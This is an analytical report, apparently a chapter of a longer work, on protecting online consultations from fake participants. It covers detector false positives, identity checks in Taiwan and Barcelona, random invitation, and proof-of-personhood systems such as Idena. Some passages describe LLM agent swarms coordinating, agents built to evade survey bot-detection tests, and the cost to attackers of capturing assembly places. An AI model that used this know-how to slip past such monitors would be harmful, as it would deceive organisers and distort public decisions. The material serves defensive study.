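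On Polis, where participants may all see the same statements, analysts have to compare the votes themselves, and many voting records can match by chance. Suppose 400 real people vote on 30 statements, and each sides with the group's majority 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of siding with it on all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2 per cent, so about 17 people will have identical records. Seventeen accounts that share the same unusual votes would be far better evidence of fake participants.

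Language models may create new patterns of coordinated behavior. In simulations reported in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents that knew their teammates' identities wrote more similar content and re-shared the same material more systematically than agents that had only a common goal. The finding is worth following up, but three runs per setting are too few to estimate an error rate.

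### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can classify most accounts correctly even when most of the accounts it flags belong to real people. Suppose 10,000 accounts take part in a consultation and 500 of them (5 per cent) are fake. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real people would flag 450 fake accounts and 475 real ones.

- It flags 450 of the 500 fakes and misses 50.
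- It also flags 475 of the 9,500 real people.

Of the 925 flagged accounts, 51 per cent belong to real people. The detector's error rate for real people is low, but there are 19 times as many of them. In general, if a share π of accounts is fake,

share of flags that are correct = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

The result depends heavily on π, the share of accounts that are fake, which the organiser doesn't know in advance. If only 1 per cent of accounts were fake, the same detector would flag 90 fakes and 495 real people, so 85 per cent of its flags would be wrong. If 30 per cent were fake, about 11 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Deleting every flagged account is therefore most harmful when few or no accounts are fake.

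A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In that case, another detector with the same error rates, applied to the 925 flagged accounts, would flag 405 fakes and only about 24 real people. But the mistakes are often related. For example, someone who signs a form letter at a rally sends the same text at the same time and from the same network as hundreds of others, so checks of text, timing and network would all wrongly flag that person.

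### Why real campaigns resemble attacks

Detectors look for many accounts that post the same message at the same time. Organisers of genuine campaigns also try to get many people to say the same thing before a deadline, so a more effective campaign looks more suspicious.

In the Idaho consultation, some of the comments that Weiss counted as human contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]", presumably because people had copied a campaign's form and forgotten to delete the prompt. In the judging test, only 29 per cent of those who saw one such comment thought a human had written it. Judges also distrusted spelling mistakes, odd punctuation and capital letters. Only a quarter thought a human had written a comment that misspelled "Medicaid", while everyone thought a human had written the fluent comment from the invented physician.

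Other checks risk excluding different groups of people. Westwood warns that puzzles designed to catch AI may shut out less educated people and non-native speakers. Weiss recommended tests such as reCAPTCHA but acknowledged that they are difficult for inexperienced users and people with some disabilities. Blocking an internet address that sends too many comments may silence a campaign whose members share an office, and blocking foreign addresses would exclude soldiers posted overseas.

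Detectors may also work less well in some languages than in others. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on Africa, recommends testing them separately for each language and dialect, with local speakers who can recognise idiom and code-switching (moving between languages in mid-conversation). A single accuracy figure for a whole country could hide the fact that a detector mostly flags one linguistic minority.

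Some human participants write with AI. In a pilot study on Prolific described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Zhang and colleagues' typing test, which allows for ordinary pasting and autocomplete, flagged 1.5 per cent of their Prolific respondents. The figures come from different surveys and don't measure the same thing, but treating all pasting as fraud would mean accusing many people. Some of them pasted a chatbot's answer, but others may have moved their own words from a notes app.

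### What an organiser can do instead of deleting accounts

Wrongly flagging real participants as fake matters most when it affects one side of a debate more than the other. In the example with 10,000 accounts, suppose that half of the real participants and all 500 fakes support a proposal. The table shows what the organiser would report.

| Treatment of flagged accounts | Reported support |
| --- | --- |
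| Count everyone | 52.5% |
| Delete them; false flags fall equally on both sides | 50.3% |
| Delete them; all false flags fall on supporters | 47.7% |
| Delete them; all false flags fall on opponents | 52.9% |

The true figure is 50 per cent. Deleting what the detector flags works well if its mistakes are random, but if they are one-sided, deletion can overcorrect by almost as much as the original error, or make the result slightly worse than doing nothing. The email filter in the net neutrality case was one-sided in a similar way.

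An organiser can publish the result with and without the suspect accounts. If support is 52.5 per cent in one count and 50.3 per cent in the other, readers can see that people are about evenly divided either way. If removing the accounts reverses the outcome, nobody should rely on the total until someone has investigated. The organiser needs to set the rule for flagging accounts before seeing how it affects the result, or they will be tempted to pick the threshold that gives the answer they prefer.

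Zhang and colleagues compared results with and without the flagged respondents on a question about whether using AI to complete surveys is ethical, where higher ratings mean more acceptance. The average rating was 2.33 among all MTurk respondents and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding the flagged respondents lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which was no longer statistically significantly different from the in-person average.

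They read this as a sign that AI responses had distorted the survey. That may be true, but real people who use AI to answer surveys are likely both to fail the tests and to approve of the practice, so removing them would lower average approval even if there were no autonomous agents. An organiser should therefore also publish how the flagged accounts voted, so that others can judge whether the filter removed fake participants or real people who share an opinion.

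The formula used for the survey platforms also lets an organiser estimate the share of fake accounts without accusing anyone. In the example, the detector flags 9.25 per cent of accounts, and (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives 5 per cent, the true share. The formula requires reliable error rates, which nobody has measured for most consultations.

Organisers can also ask flagged participants to confirm their contributions. This spares everyone else the trouble, but a missing reply is weak evidence that a contribution is fake. When the South Coast air district contacted 172 people, only five replied. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* sensibly advises that agencies use any such measure only as far as they can without discouraging legitimate comments.

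### Continuous monitoring and a shared observatory

Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about AI swarms, want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for coordination that is unlikely to be innocent. Outsiders would audit the detectors, which would analyse behaviour rather than the truth of posts so that nobody has to decide what is true. Platforms would have to tell people promptly when they flag an account, so that mistakes can be found.

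The focus on coordination fits the evidence from Idaho, where the address and timing revealed the machine-made comments but the text did not. But Schroeder and colleagues give no detection or false-positive rates for the systems they have in mind, and they expect attackers to train swarms to imitate real grassroots activity. A legal duty to detect "swarms" would need a definition that a court could apply. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* argues that researchers should measure features such as persistent identities and shared goals by degree, because real operations will have only some of them.

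Public audits also conflict with keeping detection methods secret. Westwood objected to Prolific that nobody can trust a detector that outsiders can't test, but the expert who knew all of Zhang's tests got past every one they tried to evade. A workable compromise might be to let vetted researchers test the current detector in private, and to publish its error rates immediately but its methods only after it is retired. Schroeder and colleagues already propose secure access for vetted researchers, though to study data and not specifically to test detectors.

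They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, since defenders can't observe how real ones make decisions. In a simulation, the researcher knows which accounts are fake, but the simulated attackers do only what the researcher thought of. Zhang's tests caught the agents of all six experts who worked without knowledge of the tests, and a defender who had tried only those agents would have thought the tests unbeatable.

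The most distinctive proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profits and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Its main value for consultations would be keeping records across many of them. A city that runs one opinion map a year has no record of what normal traffic looks like and may never see the same attacker twice. An observatory that received data from several federal proceedings could have noticed that one of the net neutrality contractors was reusing names.

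To do that, it would need to know who had commented on what, which is sensitive because it can reveal people's political opinions. Schroeder and colleagues recommend narrow, privacy-preserving inputs but don't specify them. Agencies could share scrambled versions of internet addresses or account details, which can be matched without being read, although common ones are easy to guess. If one city wrongly flagged an advocacy group, every other city that used the list could also suspect the group's members, so the group would need a way to see the evidence and have the entry removed everywhere.

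## Checking identity and inviting participants at random

An organiser can decide who may take part before anyone joins, rather than detect fake accounts afterwards. One method is to admit every eligible person who passes an identity check, which makes each false identity harder to create. Another is to admit only people drawn at random from a list. A false identity on the list then gets in only if it is drawn, and creating more outside the list has no effect. Taiwan's government has used both methods.

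### Logging in to Join

Taiwan's National Development Council opened the participation website Join in February 2015. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation*, anyone legally registered in Taiwan can propose a policy there, and the responsible agencies must give a reasoned response to any proposal that gains 5,000 supporters. Because the threshold is fixed, a forger can work out how many fake supporters a proposal needs, such as 1,000 for one that already has 4,000 real supporters.

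People log in to Join with accounts they already have. In the National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of 1,754 members, 51 per cent had used Facebook, 50 per cent Google, 17 per cent an email account and 5 per cent Yahoo. The council notes that one member may log in with several email addresses, so logins alone cannot ensure that each supporter is counted only once. Since July 2018, Join has also had a one-time verification. Someone with both a Google and a Facebook account could still support a proposal twice unless the verification ties both accounts to the same person.

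A phone check on a Taipei city website shows how such a link can work, though Join's own check may work differently. According to the Taipei City Government's *「單一身分驗證入口」(iSSO)驗證方式* (2023), the user enters a national ID number, birth date, phone number and carrier, then types in a code sent by text. A similar commercial service, described in TWCA's *Mobile ID門號認證服務使用者約定條款及隱私權告知條款* (2023), checks with the carriers whether a phone number matches an ID number. A forger with a stolen list of names and numbers, like the one LCX used in the net neutrality campaign, would still lack the phones that receive the codes.

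The Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for public projects, relied on Join's verification for a public vote. According to the Presidential Hackathon's *民眾平方投票說明* (2021), each voter had 99 points, and *n* votes for one project used *n*² points. One person could give a project at most nine votes, using 81 points. Someone with ten accounts could give it 90 votes, which would take 8,100 points from a single account. This method, called quadratic voting, restrains strong support only if each person has one account.

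### Barcelona's register of residents

Barcelona runs its consultations on Decidim, open-source participation software, and can check voters against the municipal register. Decidim's *The first participatory budgets in the city* (2026) describes the 2020 budget process, in which residents aged 14 and over decided how to spend €30 million. They submitted 1,982 proposals, and city staff judged 823 of them feasible. Residents narrowed these to 204 and chose 76 in a final vote.

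The city checked everyone in the final vote against the register, but voters did not have to create an account. They could prove their eligibility and vote in one visit to the site. Residents who struggled with the website could get help from staff at municipal buildings. Of the 64,571 participants, 11,970 (19 per cent) took part in person.

To cast fake votes, an attacker needs the details of real residents on the register. The supply of these is limited, and he can't add to it by opening email accounts. If he votes in a resident's name and the resident later tries to vote, the conflict should reveal the fraud. The FCC accepted any number of comments under one name, so the people whose names appeared on fake comments had no such warning.

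Decidim's account of the vote mentions no fraud and no drop in participation, but the project wrote it to show what its software can do. Barcelona City Council counted just over 32,000 registered participants on its platform in 2019, about half the number who took part in the budget process. A vote with identity checks can therefore draw a large turnout, at least when voters are deciding how to spend €30 million. We can't tell from these numbers how many more people would have voted without the check.

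Barcelona City Council received 1,739 proposals for the 2024–2027 budget, 12 per cent fewer than in the earlier process. The drop could have many causes, and writing a proposal is a different task from voting. According to Pocket Barcelona, a guide for English-speaking residents, voters in May 2025 again had to be on the register, and people without a digital ID could vote at 230 help points.

### The 2024 assembly in Taiwan

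On March 23, 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI against false information, including forged videos and images. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the lab and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University as partners. Tang, then the digital minister, said Taiwan's rules against deepfake advertisements originated in the assembly, so the result mattered to companies that sell advertising and to the fraudsters who buy it.

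The government texted 200,000 mobile numbers, which Participedia describes as randomly generated. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 1,760 people gave valid responses, or 0.9 per cent of the numbers texted. The organisers chose participants from them to match the national population by gender, age and place of residence. 447 people attended both sessions that afternoon, in 44 groups of about ten.

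The texts came from 111, a number reserved for official messages. Tang explained elsewhere that each message shows the agency's name and the last three digits of the recipient's phone number. This helps people recognise a real invitation but does not verify who is holding the phone. The ministry describes no identity check on participants beyond the texted number. For another process, the Ideathon, Tang called a local phone number "rudimentary authentication". Taiwanese people abroad could instead use FidO, a state login app.

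Tang has said of the assembly that "the Beijing trolls cannot enter this protected conversation", but the random draw did not protect every recruitment route. A troll without a Taiwanese number would not have received a text. The organisers also wanted digital professionals, about 50 under the original plan, and recruited them by sending a survey link to registered digital and media companies or sharing it on social networks. Recipients could forward the link to anyone. The organisers planned to put these recruits in discussion groups of their own, which would have limited whom an intruder could influence.

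### What a random draw does to an attack

If an organiser fills 500 places by drawing at random from a complete list of eligible people, an actor who controls 1 per cent of the identities on the list can expect to get five places. The chance of getting ten or more is only about 3 per cent. Opening 10,000 fake accounts would not help, because none of them would be on the list. In an open consultation with 500 real participants, the actor could supply half the votes with 500 fake accounts, but to expect half the places in the draw, they would have to control half the list.

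A random draw greatly increases *n* in the rough formula for the cost of an attack, *n* × *p*. In a country with 10 million mobile numbers, an attacker would need 100,000 to control 1 per cent of them. At $3 a month each, as in the Community Notes estimate, they would cost $300,000 a month, or $60,000 for each of the five places they could be expected to win. X relies on the same principle when it selects the contributors it asks to rate a note.

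The protection random invitation gives depends on the list used for the draw. Taiwan's organisers drew phone numbers, so someone with two phones had two chances of being invited, and an attacker could get onto the list by buying numbers. Drawing from a population register would prevent both problems, but the organisers would then need a way to reach people by name.

Most people who receive an invitation do not reply, and this can undo much of the protection. Let *a* be the attacker's share of the identities invited, *w* the share of those that reply, and *r* the share of everyone else who replies. The attacker's share of the volunteers is then

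*aw* / (*aw* + (1 − *a*)*r*).

If everyone is equally willing to take part, *w* equals *r* and the result is *a*. But an attacker will answer every invitation. The table assumes this, and also that he holds 1 per cent of the identities and that the organiser then picks 500 of the volunteers at random.

| Share of other people who reply | Attacker's share of volunteers | Expected places out of 500 |
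| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 5 |
| 50% | 2% | 10 |
| 10% | 9% | 46 |
| 0.88%, as in Taiwan | 53% | 267 |

On Taiwan's figures, the attacker would hold 2,000 of the 200,000 phones that received a text. All 2,000 would reply, but only about 1,740 real people would. An attacker with only 0.1 per cent of all phone numbers could still expect 51 places. In the imaginary country with 10 million numbers, those phones would cost $30,000 a month, or about $590 a place. That is far below the $60,000 a place calculated by assuming that the attacker's phones and real people reply at the same rate.

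A real group can benefit in the same way, without any deception. If 1 per cent of the population cares intensely about a subject and everyone else is indifferent, that group could fill half the assembly. The Taiwanese assembly had a milder version of this problem. The organisers wanted people who need a computer or the internet at work to make up about half of the participants, in line with the national workforce, but they made up 93 per cent of those surveyed. About 88 per cent had a college or graduate degree. Tang has said that the assembly mirrored the population in education, among other traits, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs lists only gender, age and residence as the traits used for matching.

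Balancing the group by age or region limits an attacker only if someone checks what volunteers say about themselves. Otherwise, an attacker can claim whichever traits are in short supply. Nobody from Kinmen or Matsu, island groups near the Chinese coast, took part in the assembly, so a fake volunteer who claimed to live there might well have been selected.

Requiring participants to attend at the same time also protected the assembly. Douceur's tests for separate identities work only if everyone takes them simultaneously, and a live discussion comes close to this. One person can answer 267 texts in a day but can't take part in 44 conversations at once. The attacker would need to hire people to attend, or use software that can talk convincingly in a group for an afternoon. Organisers can also try to raise the reply rate with reminders or payment. In the table, raising it from 0.88 to 10 per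 cent reduces the attacker's expected places from 267 to 46.

### Who cannot take part

Identity checks exclude some of the people a consultation is meant to hear, such as those with no national ID or no phone in their own name. Nationality For All, which studies statelessness and citizenship, found it unclear whether foreign residents, refugees and stateless people would be able to use Taiwan's new digital identity wallet, which was still in testing. State logins may also start with few users. Registering for FidO required a citizen certificate, and the Ministry of the Interior's *安全、隱私的無密碼新時代機制推廣說明會報名簡章* (2021) reported just over 90,000 active devices nearly two years after the service began.

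Even people with the right documents may give up. Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking community, archived a forwarded appeal for support for a Join petition about teaching sign language to young children with hearing loss. The appeal included an apology that signing took two verifications and was awkward for people not used to phones. This is one anecdote, but it shows how identity checks can burden these people and the small groups that need 5,000 signatures.

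In the National Development Council's survey, 87 per cent of respondents were satisfied with Join's one-time verification. The survey covered only members who had logged in during the previous six months, so it excluded anyone who had tried to join and failed. It also found that members were younger and better educated than other Taiwanese internet users. The difference in university education was 30 percentage points, though the login may have had little to do with it.

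To reduce exclusion, Barcelona offers help in person. Nearly 12,000 people took part this way, so the need was substantial. Such help requires staff and buildings, which a city has but a volunteer group running a Polis conversation usually doesn't. It also doesn't help people who are missing from the register.

A draw shuts out almost everyone. Tang argues that people who did not get a text may have friends or family who did, so their ideas could still reach the assembly. The government texted roughly one in 115 of Taiwan's 23 million or so people, and about one in 50,000 took part. Someone who knows 150 people would probably know a person who got a text, but would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of knowing a participant. The better defence is that a randomly chosen group can represent people who have no contact with it, as a poll does, although the reply rate of 0.9 per cent weakens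 that defence here.

Organisers can reduce the exclusion by restricting the vote but leaving comments open. Colectic (2020), a Catalan technology cooperative, describes a Decidim setting in which anyone may comment but only invited people may make proposals or vote. People who weren't invited can then contribute arguments without affecting the vote totals. But fake accounts can still flood the comments, so someone has to moderate them.

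### Anonymity and stolen data

People may keep quiet if they have to identify themselves before criticising a government or an employer. *Masks Off, Risks On*, a petition against a Philippine plan to link social media accounts to registered SIM cards, argues that critics could be traced to their homes, and that people who use pseudonyms to discuss their sexuality or health would lose that protection. It also warns that hackers could steal government IDs from a platform. The petition does not document any of these harms. But LCX obtained most of its names from a data breach, so ID numbers stored by a consultation may also be stolen and used to forge responses.

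Defenders of identity checks reply that an organiser can confirm that someone is eligible without learning how that person voted. A European project called DECODE tried this in an experiment with Decidim. According to U4SSC's *Blockchain for smart sustainable cities*, the system verified people before they signed petitions, and not even its administrators could see who they were or how they had voted. The next section explains anonymous credentials, which develop this idea further.

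This answers the objection about votes better than the one about speech, because a comment about a small workplace can identify its author even without a name. Somebody also still has to check the author's documents, and people who fear the state may not be reassured by a technical promise from a state agency. An organiser who needs only a rough idea of opinion on a low-stakes question could reasonably accept some risk of fraud and keep the consultation anonymous.

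Random invitation exposes fewer people because only those drawn have to give their details. But it gives the organisers more power, since they draw the numbers, choose among the volunteers and write the options for discussion. In Taiwan, seven experts advised on the reading material, and the ministry described its sampling method as publicly transparent. Outsiders can check such a draw only if the organisers publish the procedure beforehand and then show that they followed it.

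### Real people acting together

An identity check would not distinguish a sincere supporter from a verified person who backs a proposal for money or as a favour. In the National Development Council's survey, 8.9 per cent of members who had taken part said that others had mobilised them on issues that didn't interest them. Getting friends to sign a petition is ordinary politics, and the council did not ask whether anyone had paid these members.

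Voting rules can make buying votes less attractive. The Presidential Hackathon let people change their votes until the poll closed, so a buyer who saw a screenshot could not be sure the vote would last. This protection does not extend to petition signatures and comments that the buyer can see on the site.

An identity check also doesn't show who wrote a comment. An advocacy group could give each of 5,000 consenting supporters a different machine-written letter to submit. Every name would be real, but officials might mistake this mass comment campaign for the separate thoughts of 5,000 people.

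### A simulated electorate with no fake accounts

*Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) tested what a coalition could do when every participant has exactly one identity. It simulated 1,000 voters who arrived one after another to vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to guarantee everyone basic housing, food and emergency healthcare.

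Before voting, each simulated voter saw up to 20 arguments on each side. The voter could then cite one of them, write a new one or give no reason. Voters could also link the argument they chose to others, to support one on the same side or rebut one on the other. The software ranked each argument by the number of voters who cited it, plus a share of the citations of the arguments it linked to.

Each argument contained one or more reasons from a fixed set of 30 per side. The researchers measured *coverage*, the share of reasons raised so far that appeared in the list a voter saw. With no attackers, average coverage was about 0.81.

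The attackers voted honestly, but each wrote an argument containing the same two reasons. They linked these arguments to the most popular argument on their own side and, as rebuttals, to the most popular one on the other side. The popularity of the linked arguments moved the attackers' arguments up the list, pushing out arguments with other reasons.

The popularity attackers could gain by linking to a popular argument depended on how much each link counted. Suppose 500 people vote on one side and 100 of them cite its leading argument. If every link counts fully, one attacker who links to that argument gains 100 points. If the software instead weights a link by the share of that side's voters who made it, the attacker gains 100 × 1/500, or 0.2 points. The table gives the average coverage under each rule.

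| Attackers among voters | Links weighted by their number of authors | All links count fully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Weighting the links helps, but a coalition of a quarter of the voters still hides more than half of the reasons from the average voter, without any fake accounts or dishonest votes. In another attack, coalition members linked their own varied arguments to the leading one. This changed the ranking but did not reduce coverage, because the arguments they promoted still contained a mix of reasons.

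The simulated voters decided according to opinions fixed in advance, so the study can't show whether hiding arguments would change a result. The researchers also assigned the reasons by hand and used templates for the text, although the abstract describes the simulator as based on language models. Real arguments overlap and are harder to sort than the simulated ones.

Alssadi and colleagues suggest merging or not recommending arguments whose reasons are already on the list. That would directly counter this attack, but the software would have to judge which arguments mean the same thing. The researchers had kept their ranking system from reading the reasons because, if an AI interpreted arguments, people could accuse it of manipulating the debate.

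Early participants have a further advantage because later ones see the arguments they write. When only 2 per cent of the simulated voters wrote their own arguments, about 800 of the 1,000 had voted before all the arguments were available. A group that arrived at the start could therefore shape the list while it held few other arguments. The figures in the table exclude this advantage because the researchers spread the attackers evenly through the voting order. They report that authentication and weighted links do not remove the threat from attackers who act first, but give no figures for it.

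One inexpensive precaution is to let all sides start together. In *Questions about vTaiwan, JOIN and Pol.is*, an undated exchange on a Taiwanese government forum, a German group asked how someone might manipulate a Polis conversation and what to consider. The reply, probably meant as advice on preventing manipulation, recommended meeting stakeholder groups beforehand and having them all share the link in the same hour. This would stop one camp from getting a head start, but organisers would first need to know which groups to invite.

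## Proof of personhood from Idena to World ID

*Proof of personhood* shows that an account belongs to a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. It is meant to avoid the problems of ordinary identity checks, which reveal who is taking part, and random selection, which leaves almost everyone out. Anyone could join a consultation and be counted once, without having to give their name. Ford argues in *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology* that digital democracy needs a way to tell real people from bot farmers' accounts without identity systems that exclude people and invite abuse.

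Cryptographers first proposed *anonymous credentials* in the 1980s and have worked on them since. These credentials let people prove one fact about themselves and nothing else, and can limit each holder to one entry without revealing who they are. Proof of personhood also requires making sure that nobody has two credentials and that the person who received a credential is the one using it. Cryptography helps much less with these two requirements, and most of the trouble with real systems has come from them.

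### One tag per consultation

The details vary, but a typical design works like this:

1. A person's phone picks a random secret number and keeps it. It sends the issuer, the body that checks people, a sealed version from which nobody can work out the secret.
2. The issuer checks that the person is human and has not enrolled before, then adds the sealed version to a list.
3. When the person enters a consultation, the phone combines the secret with the consultation's name to make a tag. The same secret and name always give the same tag.
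4. The phone also makes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the tag comes from a secret whose sealed version is on the list. The proof does not reveal which entry on the list it is.
5. The organiser's software checks the proof and compares the tag with those it has already accepted. If the tag is new, the entry counts. If the tag has appeared before, the software refuses it.

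In one simple version, each consultation has its own base number. The phone raises the base to the power of the secret, divides by a fixed prime number and keeps the remainder as the tag. With a prime of 23, two people would get these tags:

| Person | Secret | Tag for buses (base 2) | Tag for housing (base 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 16 | 12 |

Ana's tag for buses is 13 because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. If she tries to vote on buses again, her phone can only produce 13. She can't make up another number, because she couldn't prove that it came from a secret on the list. Someone who compares the two consultations sees 13 and 16 in one and 2 and 12 in the other, with nothing to show which tags belong to the same person. With numbers this small, they could find out by trying every possible secret. Real systems use numbers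 so large that no known method could do this in a useful time.

The organiser has to choose the consultation's name honestly, because an organiser who reused a name from another consultation could link each person's answers across the two. Using two names for one consultation would let people vote twice. Publishing the name beforehand lets outsiders check for both problems.

The tag also protects only the credential, so a website may still recognise a visitor by their browser or internet address. Anyone who obtains a person's secret can recalculate every tag it has produced. If the organisers publish each vote next to its tag, the thief could then look up how that person voted in every past consultation.

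If Ana loses or breaks her phone and the issuer gives her a new secret, she gets a new tag and can vote again in any consultation that is still open. If the issuer refuses, she can no longer take part. An issuer could avoid this dilemma by making replacement secrets valid only for consultations that open later.

### Making sure that nobody enrols twice

Everything above depends on step 2, in which the issuer checks that a person is new. Developers have tried or proposed five main ways to do this.

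| Method | What stops a second enrolment | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gatherings at the same time | Nobody can be in two places at once | Everyone has to travel at a set hour |
| Online tests at the same time | Few people can take two tests at once | Software may learn to pass |
| Vouching | Members check newcomers | Members can help fakes to join |
| Iris scans | A repeat scan matches one on file | People need access to a scanner |
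| Government documents | The state keeps a record of each person | Some people have no documents |

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist in Lausanne, proposed gatherings he called *pseudonym parties*. People meet in many places at the same hour, the organisers close the doors at a fixed time, and everyone inside receives one anonymous token on the way out, without showing an identity document. This comes close to Douceur's condition that everyone be tested simultaneously, and it relies on each person having one body instead of on computing power, which people have in unequal amounts. But dishonest organisers could give their friends extra tokens, so outsiders would need a way to count the attendees. The parties also exclude anyone who is ill, in prison or at work at that hour.

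Proof of Humanity is a blockchain project that had about 17,000 members in 2022. Applicants submit a video and a deposit, and at least one verified member has to vouch for them. For several days, any member can challenge the application before an online court and win the deposit if the court agrees. A single accepted fake can vouch for others, so most of the protection comes from the challenges. Challengers have to judge a video, which gets harder as AI-generated video improves.

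People can enrol with an iris scan without identity documents or friends to vouch for them, but the system has to compare each newcomer with everybody already enrolled, so rare errors add up. If the scans of two different people matched by accident once in a billion comparisons, a system with 10 million people enrolled would wrongly turn away about 1 per cent of newcomers as duplicates. People also can't replace their irises if someone steals the data.

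Someone with a government document could enrol from home, because the state has already checked them in person. British Columbia issues a digital "Person Credential" of roughly this kind. The method can't cover people who are missing from the state's records.

### Idena's two-minute test

Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, is the best-studied attempt to verify personhood without documents or body scans. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman trace its history up to May 2022 in *Compressed to 0*. Nikulin co-founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so they have a stake in the project, although the paper's findings are unflattering to it.

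Every one to three weeks, all members took a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other members. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two different orders, only one of which told a story. Because everyone took the test at once, a person could rarely pass it for two accounts and very rarely for three, though this estimate is based on anecdotes.

Members who passed the test earned tokens, which they could sell. The designers expected people to try to sell their accounts too, so the software locked a fifth of each account's earnings. Withdrawing this money destroyed the account's verified status. A buyer risked the seller, who still knew the password, withdrawing it right after the sale. The buyer would also have to keep passing the test every few weeks.

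Ohlhaver and colleagues report that the two defences stopped bots from creating fake accounts and kept account sales from becoming a serious problem. The period they studied ended before ChatGPT was released, and they warn that newer models might solve the puzzles. In August 2022, Idena began adding visual noise to the photos to make them harder for software to recognise.

### Real people in other people's pools

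The first sign of trouble was that many accounts sent their earnings to the same wallet at the same time. Then modified versions of Idena's software appeared that let people take the test without seeing the private key that controls their account. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the test for cash. An operator in Indonesia turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts.

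Ohlhaver and colleagues call this *puppeteering*. The operator pays people to prove they are human, keeps their keys and collects their tokens. A real person took the test for every account.

Idena's members doubted that they could ban the pools, because banned operators would return under new names, so in March 2021 they let accounts join a pool openly. This gave operators an incentive to declare their pools, because a pool could run one computer on the network instead of one for each account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, independent accounts fell from 62 to 27 per cent of the network, while pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent.

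The researchers then examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In every one, accounts acted at the same instant or in sequence and passed their earnings to the operator, which suggests that the operator held the keys. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same operator, so there were 23 operators in all.

| In May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
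| Independent accounts | 27% | 18% |
| All pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 operators | at least 40% | 48% |
| The three biggest operators | 19% | 24% |

The network had roughly 15,000 accounts at the time, so the 23 operators averaged about 260 each and the three biggest about 950. The true share under outside control was probably higher than 40 per cent, because the researchers did not examine another 84 pools, which held 21.5 per cent of accounts.

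An account usually earned between $2 and $14 per test, which took 15 to 30 minutes of a person's time. Nobody has a full record of what the operators paid people. If they paid the median local wage, which the researchers put at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, 15 minutes would have cost them 18 to 55 cents. At the median reward of $14, an operator would have kept more than $13 per test.

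### Human, but under whose control?

Operators replied that they provided a service. Members had to keep a computer running, stay online for the test and turn tokens into local money, and some were glad to let someone else handle this. Some pools may well have been cooperatives or families. The same pattern of payments could come from people who had agreed to a fair deal or from people who did not know what they had given up.

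Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that at least 40 per cent of the network was puppeteered, because the operators held the keys and nobody seemed able to hold the operators to account. The evidence that operators controlled the keys is strong, but the evidence about accountability is indirect. The researchers found no advertisements for key-keeping services, no lawsuits and no complaints from participants on the community's forums, and the known operators worked in countries with weak courts. The lack of complaints could also mean that participants were satisfied. Operators with about 14 per cent of accounts admitted paying people to take the test, but that is not an admission of deceiving them. The most troubling evidence is a video from an Egyptian operator that showed children taking part. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had paid the children or whether the children thought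 it was a game.

Buying accounts can distort a consultation even if every participant knew the terms and was happy with the pay. The test shows only that a human was present for two minutes. Whoever holds the key controls the account for the next three weeks, so an operator with 950 keys could cast 950 votes that express one opinion. The organisers also don't learn what a person who sells her vote for a dollar thinks of the bus routes.

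Idena limited the pools' influence by giving each declared pool a single vote. In May 2022, the large pools held 61 per cent of accounts but 2.4 per cent of votes, while independent accounts had about 89 per cent of votes. This worked because operators cared more about tokens than votes and saved money by declaring their pools. Someone who rents people to sway a consultation wants the votes, so they would keep the pool secret.

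Better privacy would make such a pool harder to find. The researchers found Idena's pools by studying years of public transactions. With unlinkable tags, an organiser can't see that the same 500 people have voted together in ten consultations. X's anomaly detection looks for this kind of repeated pattern. The organiser could still compare votes and arrival times within one consultation, but the pool's operator can tell people to vary both.

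### The 2024 proposal for personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general standard that an iris scanner, a state or a network of friends could each meet. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and non-profits. They disclose that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Tools for Humanity, which led the development of World ID. They say they endorse no particular system.

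Under Adler and colleagues' definition, an issuer gives each person at most one personhood credential, and the holder can use it under a different pseudonym with each service. Nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their data. Adler and colleagues argue that such credentials would withstand advances in AI because AI can't pass for a person offline or break well-designed cryptography. They also want credentials to expire or require a fresh check from time to time, so that a stolen or sold one stops working.

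They prefer several issuers to one, so that people could choose whom to trust and no single body could shut someone out. But a person can then collect a credential from each issuer, so a hostile person can have five accounts if there are five issuers.

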